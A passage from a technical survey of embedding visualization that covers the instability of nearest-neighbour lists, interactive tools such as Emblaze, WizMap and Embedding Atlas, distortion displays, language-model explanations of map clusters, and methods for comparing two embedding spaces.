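Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only these choices. They looked up the ten nearest neighbours of "international" each time. Only "metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists, and each pair of lists shared four words on average. "Philadelphia" was on one list, "Chicago" on another and "jazz" on the third.

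Rare words were less stable than common ones, but even words that occurred 100 to 200 times often had unstable neighbours. Longer lists did not help, since with the GloVe method two runs shared about the same proportion of 100 neighbours as of ten. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, showed that including or leaving out particular training documents could also change the distances between neighbours substantially, especially in small collections.

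More recent tests have found similar instability in other kinds of model. In *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026), Méroué, Gandon and Monnin used five random seeds to train each of several models that embed knowledge graphs, which store facts such as the capital of a country as links between entities. For one model, DistMult, two runs shared an average of 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours on a standard dataset, although the runs had almost identical accuracy scores. Training with the same seed on a different type of graphics processor changed the neighbours about as much as a new seed did. A model with a good accuracy score may therefore still produce different neighbours when retrained. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) reports that adding dimensions often stopped making neighbours more stable at around 300 dimensions.

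These experiments used word and graph models that researchers can train many times. They do not show how much the neighbours in a large text model would change between training runs, because retraining one to check would be very expensive. This variation hardly matters to someone studying how a particular released model behaves, since its weights are fixed. It matters when someone treats the neighbour list as evidence about the world, for example as evidence that a newspaper associates two words. An association that appears in only one of three runs may be an accident of training.

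Antoniak and Mimno recommend never relying on a single model for such claims, and instead training several models on random samples of the documents and averaging the distances. This takes several training runs, which few people can afford for anything larger than a word model. A user of a large released model can only check whether models from other developers give similar neighbours.

### What a correct list leaves out

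Even a complete list in a stable model with no hubs shows only one small region. If 100 objects are spaced evenly around a ring and $k=2$, each object's list contains the objects on either side of it. If the same objects lay along an open chain, every list would be the same except those of the two objects at the ends. A user who opened ten lists at random would probably not notice the difference. Together, the 100 lists form a graph that captures the whole shape, and UMAP draws its map from this kind of graph.

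Neighbour lists also omit the relation between clusters, for a similar reason. If a collection has two clusters of 1,000 songs and $k$ is 10, every song's list may contain only songs from its own cluster. Moving the clusters twice as far apart would then change none of the lists. Density is partly visible if the tool shows distances, since a tenth neighbour at 0.2 suggests a more crowded region than one at 0.6. The order of the names alone does not show density, so a list without distances could not have revealed the weak clusters in Bergam and colleagues' impostor data.

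A list also does not explain why two objects are close. Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine people who work with embeddings. Some relied heavily on neighbours to find faults, and one called them "the most important tool we have". Another reported that an image model's clusters grouped pictures by surface features instead of by what they meant. A neighbour list from such a model would correctly show which pictures were closest in the embedding, but they would not be similar in the way the user wanted.

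Splitting cosine similarity into each coordinate's contribution, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, can show whether one coordinate dominates, but most coordinates have no meaning a person could read. Changing the object itself is usually more useful. If two wine reviews are neighbours, the user can delete the valley's name from one, recompute its embedding and see whether the other review is still on the list.

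## How hovering, selecting and filtering join the map to the neighbours

One of the nine people Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed did not use t-SNE much because "it's hard for me to pose different questions to it". A fixed picture cannot show which dots are neighbours in the original space or what the objects in an island have in common. Interactive tools let users answer such questions through linked views, where pointing at or selecting objects in one view changes what the others show. For example, clicking a dot may open a list of its neighbours, and choosing a country in a bar chart may hide half the map.

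Hovering, selecting and filtering each start a calculation, which may use the full embeddings, the positions on the map, or other information such as prices and dates. Users need to know which data it uses, because a calculation on the full embeddings can reveal errors in the map, while one on the map's positions repeats them.

### Hovering and clicking

In most tools, hovering over a dot shows the object it represents, such as a text or a photograph. A researcher who tried Emblaze on 1,500 small pieces of mammograms first hovered over dots to learn which parts of the map contained lesions and which normal tissue. Hovering shows what a region contains but not whether its objects are close in the original space, because the tool only looks up each object.

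Smilkov and colleagues' Embedding Projector is a web application with the map in the centre, controls for colours and labels on the left, and a search box and neighbour list on the right. When the user clicks a dot, the program highlights the listed neighbours on the map. A highlighted dot far from the chosen one is a missing neighbour. A dot beside the chosen one with no highlight may be a false neighbour, but it may also be the eleventh closest object when the list has only ten places. Lengthening the list helps to distinguish these cases.

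Emblaze makes missing neighbours easier to spot by drawing a line from the dot under the pointer to each of its nearest neighbours in the original space. The longer the lines, the more the map has separated points that are close in that space. A user can quickly find regions with long lines by sweeping the pointer across the map.

The lines do not reveal false neighbours, however. If an object's ten neighbours all lie within a centimetre of it on the screen, every line is short, even if 200 unrelated objects lie within the same centimetre. Hubs can also produce long lines on a good map. If thousands of objects have the same photograph in their neighbour lists, no layout can place it close to all of them.

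In *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings*, Liu, Bremer and colleagues draw similar lines between words and make them thicker for closer neighbours. A long, thick line shows that the map has placed two very similar words far apart. A long, thin line is less worrying, because the words may not be very similar.

Another technique colours every dot by its distance in the original space from the object under the pointer. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) credits it to Aupetit, who introduced it in 2007. It shows both kinds of error without a choice of $k$. False neighbours are nearby dots coloured as "far", and missing neighbours are distant dots coloured as "near". But the colours can no longer show anything else, such as the topic of each text. In many dimensions, most distances are also so similar that nearly all the dots would have the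 same colour. Stretching the colour scale would make the differences visible but also exaggerate them.

### Selecting a group

With a lasso, the user draws a loop on the map and the program selects the dots inside it. The selection depends only on positions on the map, so it includes any false neighbours inside the loop and leaves out any missing neighbours outside it. Suppose 100 songs form a group in the original space, and the map shows 80 of them in one island together with 20 unrelated songs. A loop drawn exactly around the island selects 100 songs, including the 20 unrelated ones, and misses 20 members of the group.

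Emblaze also offers Radius Select, which uses distances in the original space. The user picks a central object $c$ and a distance $r$, and the program selects every object $x$ with $d(x,c)\le r$. The selected dots may be scattered over the map, a sign that the map distorts these distances.

A radius can still select the wrong objects. If a group is long and thin, a radius that reaches both ends also takes in objects on either side of the group. In many dimensions, the selection can also depend heavily on $r$. For example, members of the two Gaussian clusters in 10,000 dimensions are typically about 141 apart within a cluster and 147 apart between clusters. Around a member of one cluster, a radius of 138 selects almost nothing, and a radius of 150 selects almost everything in both.

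Searching for a word selects objects by their text, without using either space. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary historian who uses WizMap to explore the abstracts of 63,000 papers on computational linguistics. She searches for "dialogue" and finds the matching papers in one cluster. If they had been scattered, the map might have split a real group, or the word might have little effect on how the model represents the papers. Checking the neighbour lists of a few matching papers would help her tell which. If the lists contained other papers on dialogue, the map would have split the group.

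Once the user has selected a group, Emblaze can list the neighbours of the whole group $S$. It takes the $k$ nearest neighbours $N(x)$ of each selected object $x$ and gives every object $y$ in these lists the score

$$\sum_{x\in S:\;y\in N(x)}\big(k-\text{rank}(y;x)\big)$$

where the closest neighbour has rank 0. The ten objects with the highest scores form the list. With $k=100$, an object that is the closest neighbour of one selected object and appears in no other list scores 100. An object with rank 60 in three lists scores $3\cdot40=120$ and comes out ahead.

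A bar beside each neighbour shows how many of the selected objects have it on their lists. The bars can reveal that a lasso selection mixes unrelated objects. If a user selects 30 big cats and 30 makes of car, "panther" and "engine" may both be on the list, but neither bar will be much more than half full. A user who reads only the words might invent a theme that connects them.

*DimBridge* (2024) mentions distortion-aware brushing, a form of lasso that corrects distortions around an area as the user selects it. DimBridge's own method explains a selected pattern with rules about the original columns of the data. Such rules work well for a column such as price, but a rule about coordinate 412 of an embedding would explain little.

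*quollr* (2025) connects the map to a tour, an animation that moves through many linear projections of the original data. In one seven-dimensional example, a UMAP map seemed to show distinct clusters, but when the user selected them, the tour showed the points lying along continuous structures. A tour through 768 dimensions would have far more views to cover, and a real separation might be hard to see in any one of them. According to *dtour*, the best-known embedding tools show only one or two fixed projections and do not let the user move smoothly between them.

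### Isolating a group

In Emblaze, a user can select a group and then use the Isolate command to hide everything except the selected dots and those close by. The dots keep their positions, so this removes clutter but doesn't correct any errors in their placement.

In the Embedding Projector, the user can isolate the selected points and run PCA or t-SNE on them alone. The new map can show differences that the old one left out. Suppose a collection of songs has a variance of 100 in one direction and 50 in another, and the map shows these two directions. The jazz songs have a variance of only 1 in each of them, but a variance of 9 in a third direction, which runs from solo piano to big band. On the full map, the jazz songs form a small blob. PCA on the jazz songs alone makes the third direction the first axis, which spreads them out.

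The direction with the most variance may not be the one that interests the user. Liu and colleagues ran PCA on a set of singular and plural nouns, hoping to see the difference between the two forms. The map mainly separated words by meaning, for example animals from fruits. They needed a custom axis to separate singular from plural.

Running t-SNE on a subset can introduce errors, because the program calculates each object's similarities only to the objects that remain. An object whose true neighbours are all outside the selection is therefore placed near other objects instead. A perplexity that suited the whole collection may also be too high for the subset. With 50 objects, a perplexity of 30 gives each object about 30 effective neighbours, which is more than half of the others.

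If the selection came from a lasso, a new map might reveal unrelated objects that the loop picked up. PCA is better for this because t-SNE tends to hide outliers.

t-SNE may produce a different layout each time it runs, so the Embedding Projector lets users save a view, including the t-SNE positions, as a small file they can share.

### Filtering by other information

Filtering keeps only the objects that meet a condition, such as wines from a certain country. Embedding Atlas, by Ren and colleagues, connects the map to a table and to charts that show the distribution of each column. With cross-filtering, selecting bars in one chart updates the map, the table and the other charts. In the wine example, choosing the United States, France and Italy keeps 140,732 of the 196,630 reviews, or about 72%.

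Cross-filtering can explain patterns on the map. If an island shrinks to a few dots when the user removes one country, most of the island's reviews are of wines from that country. The user can also select an island and see how its prices and scores differ from those of the whole collection. This is less reliable than filtering by country, because the charts describe every selected dot, including false neighbours.

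The imaginary analyst in the example also looks for good wines at low prices. She charts price against score, selects the reviews with high scores and relatively low prices, and finds that many are of French wines. This result doesn't depend on the map or the embeddings, so their errors can't affect it. But to tell whether French wines are overrepresented, she has to compare their share of her selection with their share of the whole collection, which is mostly reviews of American wines. If a fifth of all the reviews were of French wines, about a fifth of a random selection would be too.

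A filter does not change the layout, which UMAP computed from all 196,630 reviews, so the user can keep track of where everything is. But the user may mistake the holes left by the removed reviews for gaps between clusters. A new map of the remaining 140,732 reviews might close the holes, since UMAP would connect each review only to neighbours from the three countries.

The neighbour list also depends on whether a tool filters before or after it searches. If it finds the ten nearest neighbours of a review and then applies a filter that keeps 70% of reviews regardless of closeness, about seven will remain. If it filters first, it will find ten neighbours, but some will be farther away than those it removed. The shorter list is better for studying the model, while the full list suits someone who wants to find similar wines from the chosen countries. Users need to know which order the tool uses.

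Ren and colleagues designed Embedding Atlas to require as little preparation as possible. A user drops a file into the browser and chooses a text column, and the program computes the embeddings, the UMAP map, the clusters and their labels. This is convenient, but the first map depends on several default settings that the user never had to think about.

### Colouring the map by its errors

Pointing and clicking reveal errors only where the user looks. A tool can instead calculate an error for every object in advance and display it on the map. Liu and colleagues colour each word by how well the map has preserved its neighbours, using the neighbours' ranks in the original space and on the map. Users can see from the colours which regions to treat with caution, then use the lines to a word's true neighbours to see what has gone wrong.

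They added these displays because language researchers who saw a word in an unexpected place tended to blame the embedding. In Liu and colleagues' experience, the projection is more often at fault, though they give no counts. The lines can help show which is at fault in a particular case. Suppose "Paris" appears among the names of animals. If its lines lead to other cities, the map has misplaced it. If they lead to the surrounding animals, the embedding also places it near them.

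*t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) displays values that t-SNE calculates but normally discards. One is the width $\sigma_i$ of each point's neighbourhood, which is small in dense regions. By default, t-viSNE colours each dot by $1/\sigma_i^2$. In one test, t-SNE drew three clusters of different densities at about the same size, but the colours showed the differences in density and made it clear that two touching clusters were separate.

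The size of each dot shows that point's share of the final t-SNE loss. The share is large when t-SNE has failed to place the point near its neighbours. On a map of iris flowers, the largest dots lay where two species overlap. The loss penalises separating neighbours more directly than it penalises placing unrelated objects together, so a small dot may still have unrelated objects around it.

To help users detect false neighbours, t-viSNE has a chart that compares each dot's $k$ nearest neighbours on the map with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space. For each $k$, it shows the average Jaccard similarity of the two lists. If two lists of ten share five objects, their similarity is $5/15\approx0.33$. The chart shows this average for both the whole map and the dots the user has lassoed, so the user can see whether the selected group is more or less accurate than the map as a whole.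 For the overlapping irises, the chart showed that the map had preserved neighbourhoods of about four flowers well, but larger ones less well.

These displays would not have exposed the impostor data that Bergam and colleagues constructed, because adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change their colours, sizes or bars.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also plot the original distances against the distances on the map, but they first rescale both so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. Distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes them to about 10.05, 10.11 and 10.20, which rescale to 0, 0.42 and 1. The plot would change slightly, but it would not show that the distances were now almost equal. A neighbour list with unscaled distances, like the Embedding Projector's, would be more useful here. The tool also does not address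 the clusters that t-SNE can produce from random data, as its creators acknowledge.

The software package in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows stretching instead of lost neighbours. It draws each dot as an ellipse, which is larger where the map has enlarged distances and longer in the direction of greatest stretching. Cartographers use the same kind of ellipse to show how a flat map distorts the globe. In one test, UMAP drew two clusters at similar sizes although one was ten times as spread out as the other. The ellipses were smaller in the wider cluster, correctly showing that UMAP had shrunk it relative to the narrower one.

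When the user hovers over a region, the package also tries to undo the stretching there. It describes the local distortion with a matrix $H$ and multiplies nearby positions by $H^{-1/2}$. If the map has doubled all horizontal distances and left vertical ones alone, then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so the correction halves the horizontal distances. Hovering over the wide cluster in the test spread its points out again, though it only partly restored the difference in size. The correction applies near the pointer and fades farther away, because no single correction suits the whole map. It also cannot repair a tear, where the map has put neighbours in separate regions.

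To find tears, the package groups pairs of neighbours by their original distance and looks for pairs that are unusually far apart on the map for their group. It flags an object if enough of its neighbours are in such pairs. On a UMAP map of 10,000 points from a scanned mammoth skeleton, it flagged 425 neighbourhoods, including some around the shoulders. The left and right shoulders are close together in three dimensions, but UMAP spread them apart as if flattening the skeleton. Someone who wanted to measure distances along the bones might not consider this an error.

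The number of flags also depends on the thresholds. In this test, at least 10% of an object's neighbours had to be badly placed, while tests on cell data used 20% and 40%. The package's developers say there is no specific rule for choosing these values. An unflagged region might therefore be flagged at a stricter setting.

### Maps of millions of objects

Drawing every object as a dot stops working when the collection is very large. Embedding Atlas can draw up to 4 million points at 60 frames per second, which is fast enough for smooth movement, and more than 10 million at 25 frames per second. Ren and colleagues measured this with artificial data on an Apple laptop chip, in a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels. That is only 2.56 million pixels, so 4 million dots cannot all be visible. The frame rate also doesn't measure the quality of the map, which the program computes before drawing it.

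Overlapping dots can hide whole categories, because the colour drawn last covers the others. Embedding Atlas avoids this by blending the colours in a way that does not depend on the drawing order. It can also draw contours that show how densely the dots are packed, as WizMap does. Both programs estimate the density by replacing each dot $y_i$ with a small, smooth hill $K_h$ of width $h$ and adding up the hills:

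$$\hat f(y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(y-y_i)$$

A small $h$ gives the contours many separate peaks, and a large $h$ merges them. The contours show the density of the dots on the map, which can differ greatly from the density of the objects in the original space because t-SNE and UMAP both even out differences in density.

WizMap adds summaries that change as the user zooms in. It first computes a flat map, usually with UMAP, and divides it into four equal squares, then divides each of these into four, and so on. For every square, it merges all the texts into one long document and looks for words that are frequent there but rare elsewhere. In its simplest form, the score of a word is

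$$\text{(occurrences in the square)}\times\log\frac{\text{number of squares}}{\text{number of squares containing the word}}$$

Suppose the map has 64 squares. If "translation" occurs 120 times in one square and appears in only four squares, its score there is $120\cdot\ln16\approx333$. If "model" occurs 200 times in the same square but appears in every square, its score is 0. The map therefore labels the square "translation". Zooming in shows labels for smaller squares, which might name particular languages.

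WizMap summarised 1.8 million texts at three zoom levels in about 55 seconds on a laptop. It is fast because it works from the map without going back to the full embeddings, so any error in the map carries over to the labels. The edges of the squares are also arbitrary, so a cluster that crosses an edge is split between two labels. A small cluster may also share its label with a larger one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the size of the squares.

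In their second example, an imaginary researcher uses CLIP embeddings to map 1.8 million prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion together with 1.8 million of its images. The images are less dense than the prompts in the "movie" region but form a dense "art portrait" region of their own. The researcher supposes that Stable Diffusion may have trouble generating realistic faces, but the same contours could appear if it generated faces well and CLIP placed pictures of actors closer to portraits than to the prompts that mention films. The researcher would have to look at the images to tell which explanation is right.

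### When an artefact gets a name

Embedding Atlas finds clusters by looking for dense regions of the flat map, then labels them. These labels fit the visible groups of points better than WizMap's fixed squares do, so they can also make an artefact look more convincing.

Suppose UMAP breaks a continuous range of wine reviews, from light to heavy wines, into two islands. The clustering program finds both islands because there is a gap between them on the map. The labelling program then compares their texts and calls them "crisp, citrus" and "rich, oak". Both labels are accurate, since reviews at the two ends of the range use different words. The clusters and names both follow from a gap that UMAP created, yet to the user the gap, clusters and names look like three pieces of evidence for separate kinds of wine.

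Even a random cut through continuous data produces a difference that someone can name. If people's heights are spread evenly from 150 to 190 centimetres and a map splits them at 170, the two halves average 160 and 180. "Taller people" accurately describes one half, but the data has no gap between the halves.

Clustering on the map can still be useful, since the islands matched known cell types well. But Lause and colleagues found that the silhouette scores of these cell types were much higher on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original gene space. A clear island is often a real group, but the gap around it exaggerates how separate the group is. Before a user names a cluster, a tool could count how many of its members' nearest neighbours in the original space belong to the same cluster. If many objects near the gap have neighbours on the other side, the gap is probably an artefact.

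Language models can write longer and more persuasive descriptions. Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026), in *LangLasso*, let the user draw a loop on a UMAP map and then ask GPT-5-mini to explain how the selected objects differ from the rest. They tested three ways of giving the model its information:

- Summary statistics, such as the average of each column inside and outside the loop, gave the most accurate descriptions.
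- A random 20% of the rows led to vaguer descriptions, some of which left out important differences or gave wrong values.
- The complete data produced richer stories with fewer exact figures, and in two of the four datasets it exceeded the amount of text that the model could process.

On a map of 333 penguins, one cluster contained birds of several species. None of the three methods produced a description that identified this mixture, although the one using summary statistics mentioned "broad variability". Someone who read only that description could easily have mistaken the cluster for one varied group. Buchmüller and colleagues warn of "misleading fluency", where persuasive writing hides factual mistakes, and recommend using the descriptions alongside other displays.

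Their tests compared the descriptions with the data inside and outside each loop. This can show whether a description is accurate, but not whether the selected objects form a group in the original space, so an accurate description of an artefact would have passed. The four datasets were also ordinary tables with readable columns, so the results may not apply to embeddings of text or images.

Liu, North and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts*, ask a language model to explain the documents' positions. Their system, CAPE, searches the flat map for clusters, outliers and documents that lie between clusters. It then gives the model both summaries of the documents and a description of what surrounds them. In a user trial, participants usually preferred these explanations to ones that described only the content.

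In one example, a message about borrowing a motorcycle for a trip lay between two clusters on a t-SNE map of 216 messages. The explanation was that it combined the theme of buying and selling with that of travel. This is plausible, but t-SNE might have placed the message there because of a poor random start. CAPE would probably have explained that position too, because it takes the layout as given and does not check it against the embeddings, a limit its developers acknowledge. A list of the message's nearest neighbours in the original space would show whether it resembles messages from both clusters.

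### Changing the layout to suit a question

Language models can also change the map. In *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that one collection can have several useful arrangements. An analyst might want to sort product reviews by product type one day and by customer satisfaction the next. An ordinary map may mix both properties and show neither clearly.

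The analyst first puts a few similar documents into groups. A language model describes what the members of each group have in common, and writes a short text about how each document fits its group. It then looks through the other documents and writes similar texts for those that seem to belong to one of the groups. The embedding model turns each of these texts into a vector $E_{\text{aug}}$, and the program combines it with the document's original embedding $E_{\text{base}}$:

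$$E'=(1-\alpha)E_{\text{base}}+\alpha E_{\text{aug}}$$

Finally, UMAP draws a new map from the combined vectors. The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the analyst's groups affect this map. With $\alpha=0$ the map stays as it was, and with $\alpha=1$ it depends only on the added texts for points where the model has written one.

The added text can make two documents close neighbours even when their original embeddings are unrelated. Suppose the documents have the embeddings $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with a cosine similarity of 0, and the language model gives both the same added text, with the embedding $(0,0,1)$. With $\alpha=0.75$, the combined vectors are $(0.25,0,0.75)$ and $(0,0.25,0.75)$, and their similarity is 0.9.

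In a demonstration, 120 Amazon reviews formed regions by product type after one grouping and by positive or negative opinion after another. The researchers also tested the method on 112 visualization papers in four known groups, simulating an analyst who gave five examples from each group. With $\alpha=0.75$, the average silhouette score of the groups on the map rose from about 0.1 to about 0.3. The share of a paper's ten nearest dots that belonged to its own group rose from 55% to about 65%.

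Adding random text from the same document instead made the groups less distinct, so the improvement came from the content of the added texts. But this control does not test whether the method would also produce clear groups from a meaningless choice of examples. A stricter test would be to group papers at random, have the language model find something they had in common, and check whether equally clear islands appeared. The model is meant to skip doubtful documents, but with five examples per group it wrote texts for about 96% of the remaining papers.

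Steering therefore sorts documents by a chosen idea, so a steered map is not evidence that the embedding model had already separated the groups. Unlike a lasso or a filter, steering also changes the vectors a tool would use to compute neighbours. If the neighbour list came from the combined vectors, it would agree with the new map partly because both included the same added texts. To check the map against the model, the tool has to keep the original embeddings and compute neighbours from them.

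## How two representations are compared

Steering creates a second set of vectors for the same documents. Researchers also often have two sets because they trained a model further, used models from two developers, or trained word embeddings on books from different periods. They then want to know which objects the two models represent differently.

### Why the coordinates do not match

Suppose one model gives "cat" the embedding $(1,0)$ and "car" $(0,1)$, while another gives "cat" $(0,1)$ and "car" $(-1,0)$. The second space is the first rotated by 90°, so the two words are at right angles in both models and their relation is the same. But the two embeddings of "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0, as if the word had changed completely, and the second model's "cat" has the same coordinates as the first model's "car".

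Training does produce such rotations. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) explains that they preserve the similarities within one model but prevent comparison of the same word across models. *Metaphors' journeys across time and genre* (2026) makes the same point about every new training run. Two models may also have different numbers of dimensions, so that one embedding cannot be subtracted from the other. Distances can differ in scale too, so *embComp* relies mainly on ranks, such as which object is another's nearest neighbour, because these can be compared whatever the scale.

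When the coordinates of two representations don't match, researchers can either align the spaces or ignore the coordinates and compare each object's neighbours.

### Rotating one space onto the other

The usual method of alignment, orthogonal Procrustes, looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings the two embeddings of each object as close together as possible:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\sum_i\|Qx_i-y_i\|^2$$

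Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of object $i$ in the two models. The exact solution is $Q=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. In the example, $Q$ is the 90° turn, which makes the two embeddings of "cat" coincide. The remaining distance between $Qx_i$ and $y_i$ measures how much object $i$ has changed.

Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, point out that this objective is contradictory because it involves matching every word with itself, including the words that have changed. For example, if one of two words in two dimensions points the same way in both models and the other has turned by 90°, the best rotation is 45°. Each word then has a similarity of 0.71 to its other version, so both seem to have changed equally. If 99 words had stayed the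 same and one had turned, the best rotation would be only about 0.6°, and the changed word would stand out. Alignment therefore works best when most objects have not changed.

Fitting the rotation only to objects that seem stable can help. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala across several centuries, uses 210 words that occur in the same form throughout. But a word can keep its spelling and change its meaning. Also, in a 300-dimensional space, for example, 210 words would leave part of the rotation undetermined.

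Gonen and colleagues found that many of the words ranked as most changed are names, because names are hard to match between spaces even when their use is the same. Earlier researchers removed names before aligning the spaces, but this also removes names whose use really differs. For example, "Harlem" mostly meant the neighbourhood in New York in tweets by performers, but a basketball team in tweets by athletes.

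### Aligning the maps

Two UMAP maps of the same collection can be hard to compare even when the embeddings are similar, because UMAP may put the same group of points on the left of one map and on the right of the other. umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP* describes three remedies. The user can make the maps separately and then apply a Procrustes transformation to the points, or start the second map from the positions in the first. The third, AlignedUMAP, computes the maps together and penalises putting the same object in different places.

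AlignedUMAP uses a penalty to encourage similar layouts across maps, but it does not align the embeddings. Each map depends on the neighbours in its own space. Raising the penalty keeps the dots in place from one map to the next but makes each map represent its own space less accurately.

The penalty can be chosen by eye. *Diversity of symptom phenotypes in SARS-CoV-2 community infections* (2021) mapped Covid symptoms for different segments of the data, such as age groups, and raised the penalty until the maps looked aligned. This makes the maps easier to read side by side, but their similarity is weak evidence that the groups had similar symptoms. A difference that remains despite the penalty is more informative.

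### Counting shared neighbours

The Embedding Comparator, by Boggust and colleagues, does not align anything. For each object $w$, it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

$$\text{LNS}(w)=\frac{|N_1(w)\cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w)\cup N_2(w)|}$$

Local neighbourhood similarity (LNS) is the Jaccard similarity between an object's lists of $k$ nearest neighbours in the two representations. It is 1 if the lists contain the same objects and 0 if they share none. The default $k$ is 50. If the two lists share 25 objects, together they contain $50+50-25=75$ different ones, so the similarity is $25/75\approx0.33$. Other tools report the overlap, the shared fraction of one list, which is $25/50=0.5$ here. An overlap of $o$ corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of $o/(2-o)$, so both measures put objects in the same order, but a reader who confuses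 them will misjudge how much the neighbourhoods changed.

The score works for models with different numbers of dimensions, and rotating or enlarging either space doesn't change it. It also helps users decide where to start. Several people whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed had been choosing words to compare by hand and worried that they would miss something unexpected.

The program displays the scores in three ways. A histogram shows how many objects have each score, with colours running from red through yellow to blue. Each model has its own map, by default a PCA map, with each dot coloured by its score, so regions where many objects have changed are easy to see. The rest of the screen shows two columns of what Boggust and colleagues call dominoes, one per object. One column starts with the objects that changed most and the other with those that changed least. Selecting part of the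 histogram or a region of a map limits the dominoes to those objects.

Each domino has two small plots side by side, which show the object and its neighbours in each model. Colours distinguish shared neighbours from those found in only one model, and lists above and below the plots give the neighbours in order of distance. The domino for "mean" compares books from the early 1800s with books from the 1990s. In the later model, one part of the plot contains mathematical words and another contains words like "convey", which also appear in the earlier model, so the word had gained a mathematical sense and kept its older one. The plots take their positions from the large maps and therefore share the maps' errors, but the lists come from the original spaces.

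### Film reviews and historical English

One test of the Embedding Comparator compared word embeddings before and after fine-tuning. A researcher took general English embeddings from fastText and trained them further in a network that predicts whether a film review is positive or negative. "Bore" was among the words that changed most. Its closest neighbours changed from words like "carrying" and "containing" to words like "boring" and "dull". The number 7 moved closer to positive adjectives, presumably because reviewers give marks out of ten. "Vietnam" and "cinematographer" hardly changed.

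Unexpectedly, "generous" had become more negative. The researcher searched the reviews and found people who gave a film two stars and said they were being generous. This explanation is convincing because it draws on the training data as well as the neighbour list. The coordinates offer a second check here, because fine-tuning starts from the old vectors instead of random ones, so the distance each word has moved is meaningful even without alignment.

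The other test used HistWords, a collection of word embeddings trained on books from different decades. Between 1900–1910 and 1990–2000, the neighbours of "gay" changed from words meaning "happy" to words meaning "homosexual", and those of "major" changed from military terms to words meaning "important". "Aids" changed from a word for helping to the name of a disease. Linguists already knew about "gay" and "major", so finding them again shows that the score can detect real changes, but it does not show how many of the other highly ranked words really changed.

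### Groups that change together

A score for each object can leave the user with thousands of separate changes to examine. Emblaze, by Sivaraman and colleagues, adds several ways to find groups of objects that change in the same way. It shows one map at a time and moves the dots smoothly to their positions in the next model's map. It uses AlignedUMAP and a Procrustes transformation to reduce irrelevant movement. The user can also align the maps on a selected group, which keeps that group as still as possible while its surroundings move.

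A line called a star trail connects each dot's old and new positions. Its width and opacity depend on the share of neighbours that have changed in the original spaces:

$$1-\frac{|N_A(x)\cap N_B(x)|}{k}$$

With $k=100$ and 30 neighbours in common, this is 0.7. The length of a trail comes from the maps and its weight comes from the embeddings, so one can be large while the other is small. A long, faint trail suggests that an object has moved on the map although its neighbours are mostly the same. A short, heavy trail marks a real change of neighbours that the maps barely show.

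For a selected group, Emblaze also lists common changes, the objects that most often join or leave the members' neighbour lists. As in Emblaze's neighbour list for a group, an object gains $k$ minus its rank for each list it joins, but here it also loses $k$ minus its old rank for each list it leaves. With $k=100$, an object that joins three lists at ranks 10, 20 and 40 and leaves one where it had rank 30 scores $90+80+60-70=160$. When Sivaraman and colleagues compared words from Google News with words from Twitter, "weed" and "acid" were among the words that joined the neighbours of a group of drug names, while "narcotic" and "amphetamines" left.

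To suggest groups, Emblaze clusters objects by how their neighbours change rather than by where they are. Let $G_x$ be the neighbours that $x$ gains between two models and $L_x$ those it loses. The distance between two objects is

$$d(x,y)=\tfrac12\big[J(G_x,G_y)+J(L_x,L_y)\big]$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard distance, 1 minus the Jaccard similarity. If $x$ and $y$ each gain 20 neighbours, 15 of them the same, the first distance is $1-15/25=0.4$. If they each lose 20, ten of them the same, the second is $1-10/30\approx0.67$. The average is about 0.53. The program clusters the objects by this distance and ranks the clusters, partly by how consistent their changes are and partly by whether they are near what the user is looking at.

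A language researcher used these suggestions to compare BERT with a version fine-tuned on a network of everyday facts. One suggested group contained 17 musical instruments, and the trails showed "bagpipe" and "piccolo" joining it after fine-tuning. Near a cluster of colours, the original model had placed phrases such as "blue umbrella", which share a word with the colours but are not colours. Both examples supported the researcher's earlier suspicion that the original model relied too much on shared words.

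### How far the neighbours go

A count of shared neighbours doesn't show where the others went. *embComp* therefore computes four measures for each object:

| Measure | What it gives for each object |
|---|---|
| Overlap | Number of its $n$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both models |
| Spread | Worst rank in one model of any of its $n$ nearest neighbours from the other |
| Distance | Distance to its nearest neighbour, second nearest and so on, in each model |
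| Density | Number of objects within a fixed radius, in each model |

Suppose an object's three nearest neighbours in one model have ranks 2, 3 and 80 in the other. The overlap is 2, because two of them are still in the top three, and the spread is 80, the largest rank. If another object's three neighbours have ranks 4, 5 and 6, the overlap is 0 but the spread is only 6. Judged by overlap alone, the second object changed more, although all its neighbours are still close. But a single distant neighbour can make the spread large even when the others stay close.

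For density, the radius is the average distance from an object to its $k$-th neighbour in the same model, which adjusts for differences in scale between models. An object with many more than $k$ others inside the radius is in a region that is dense for that model.

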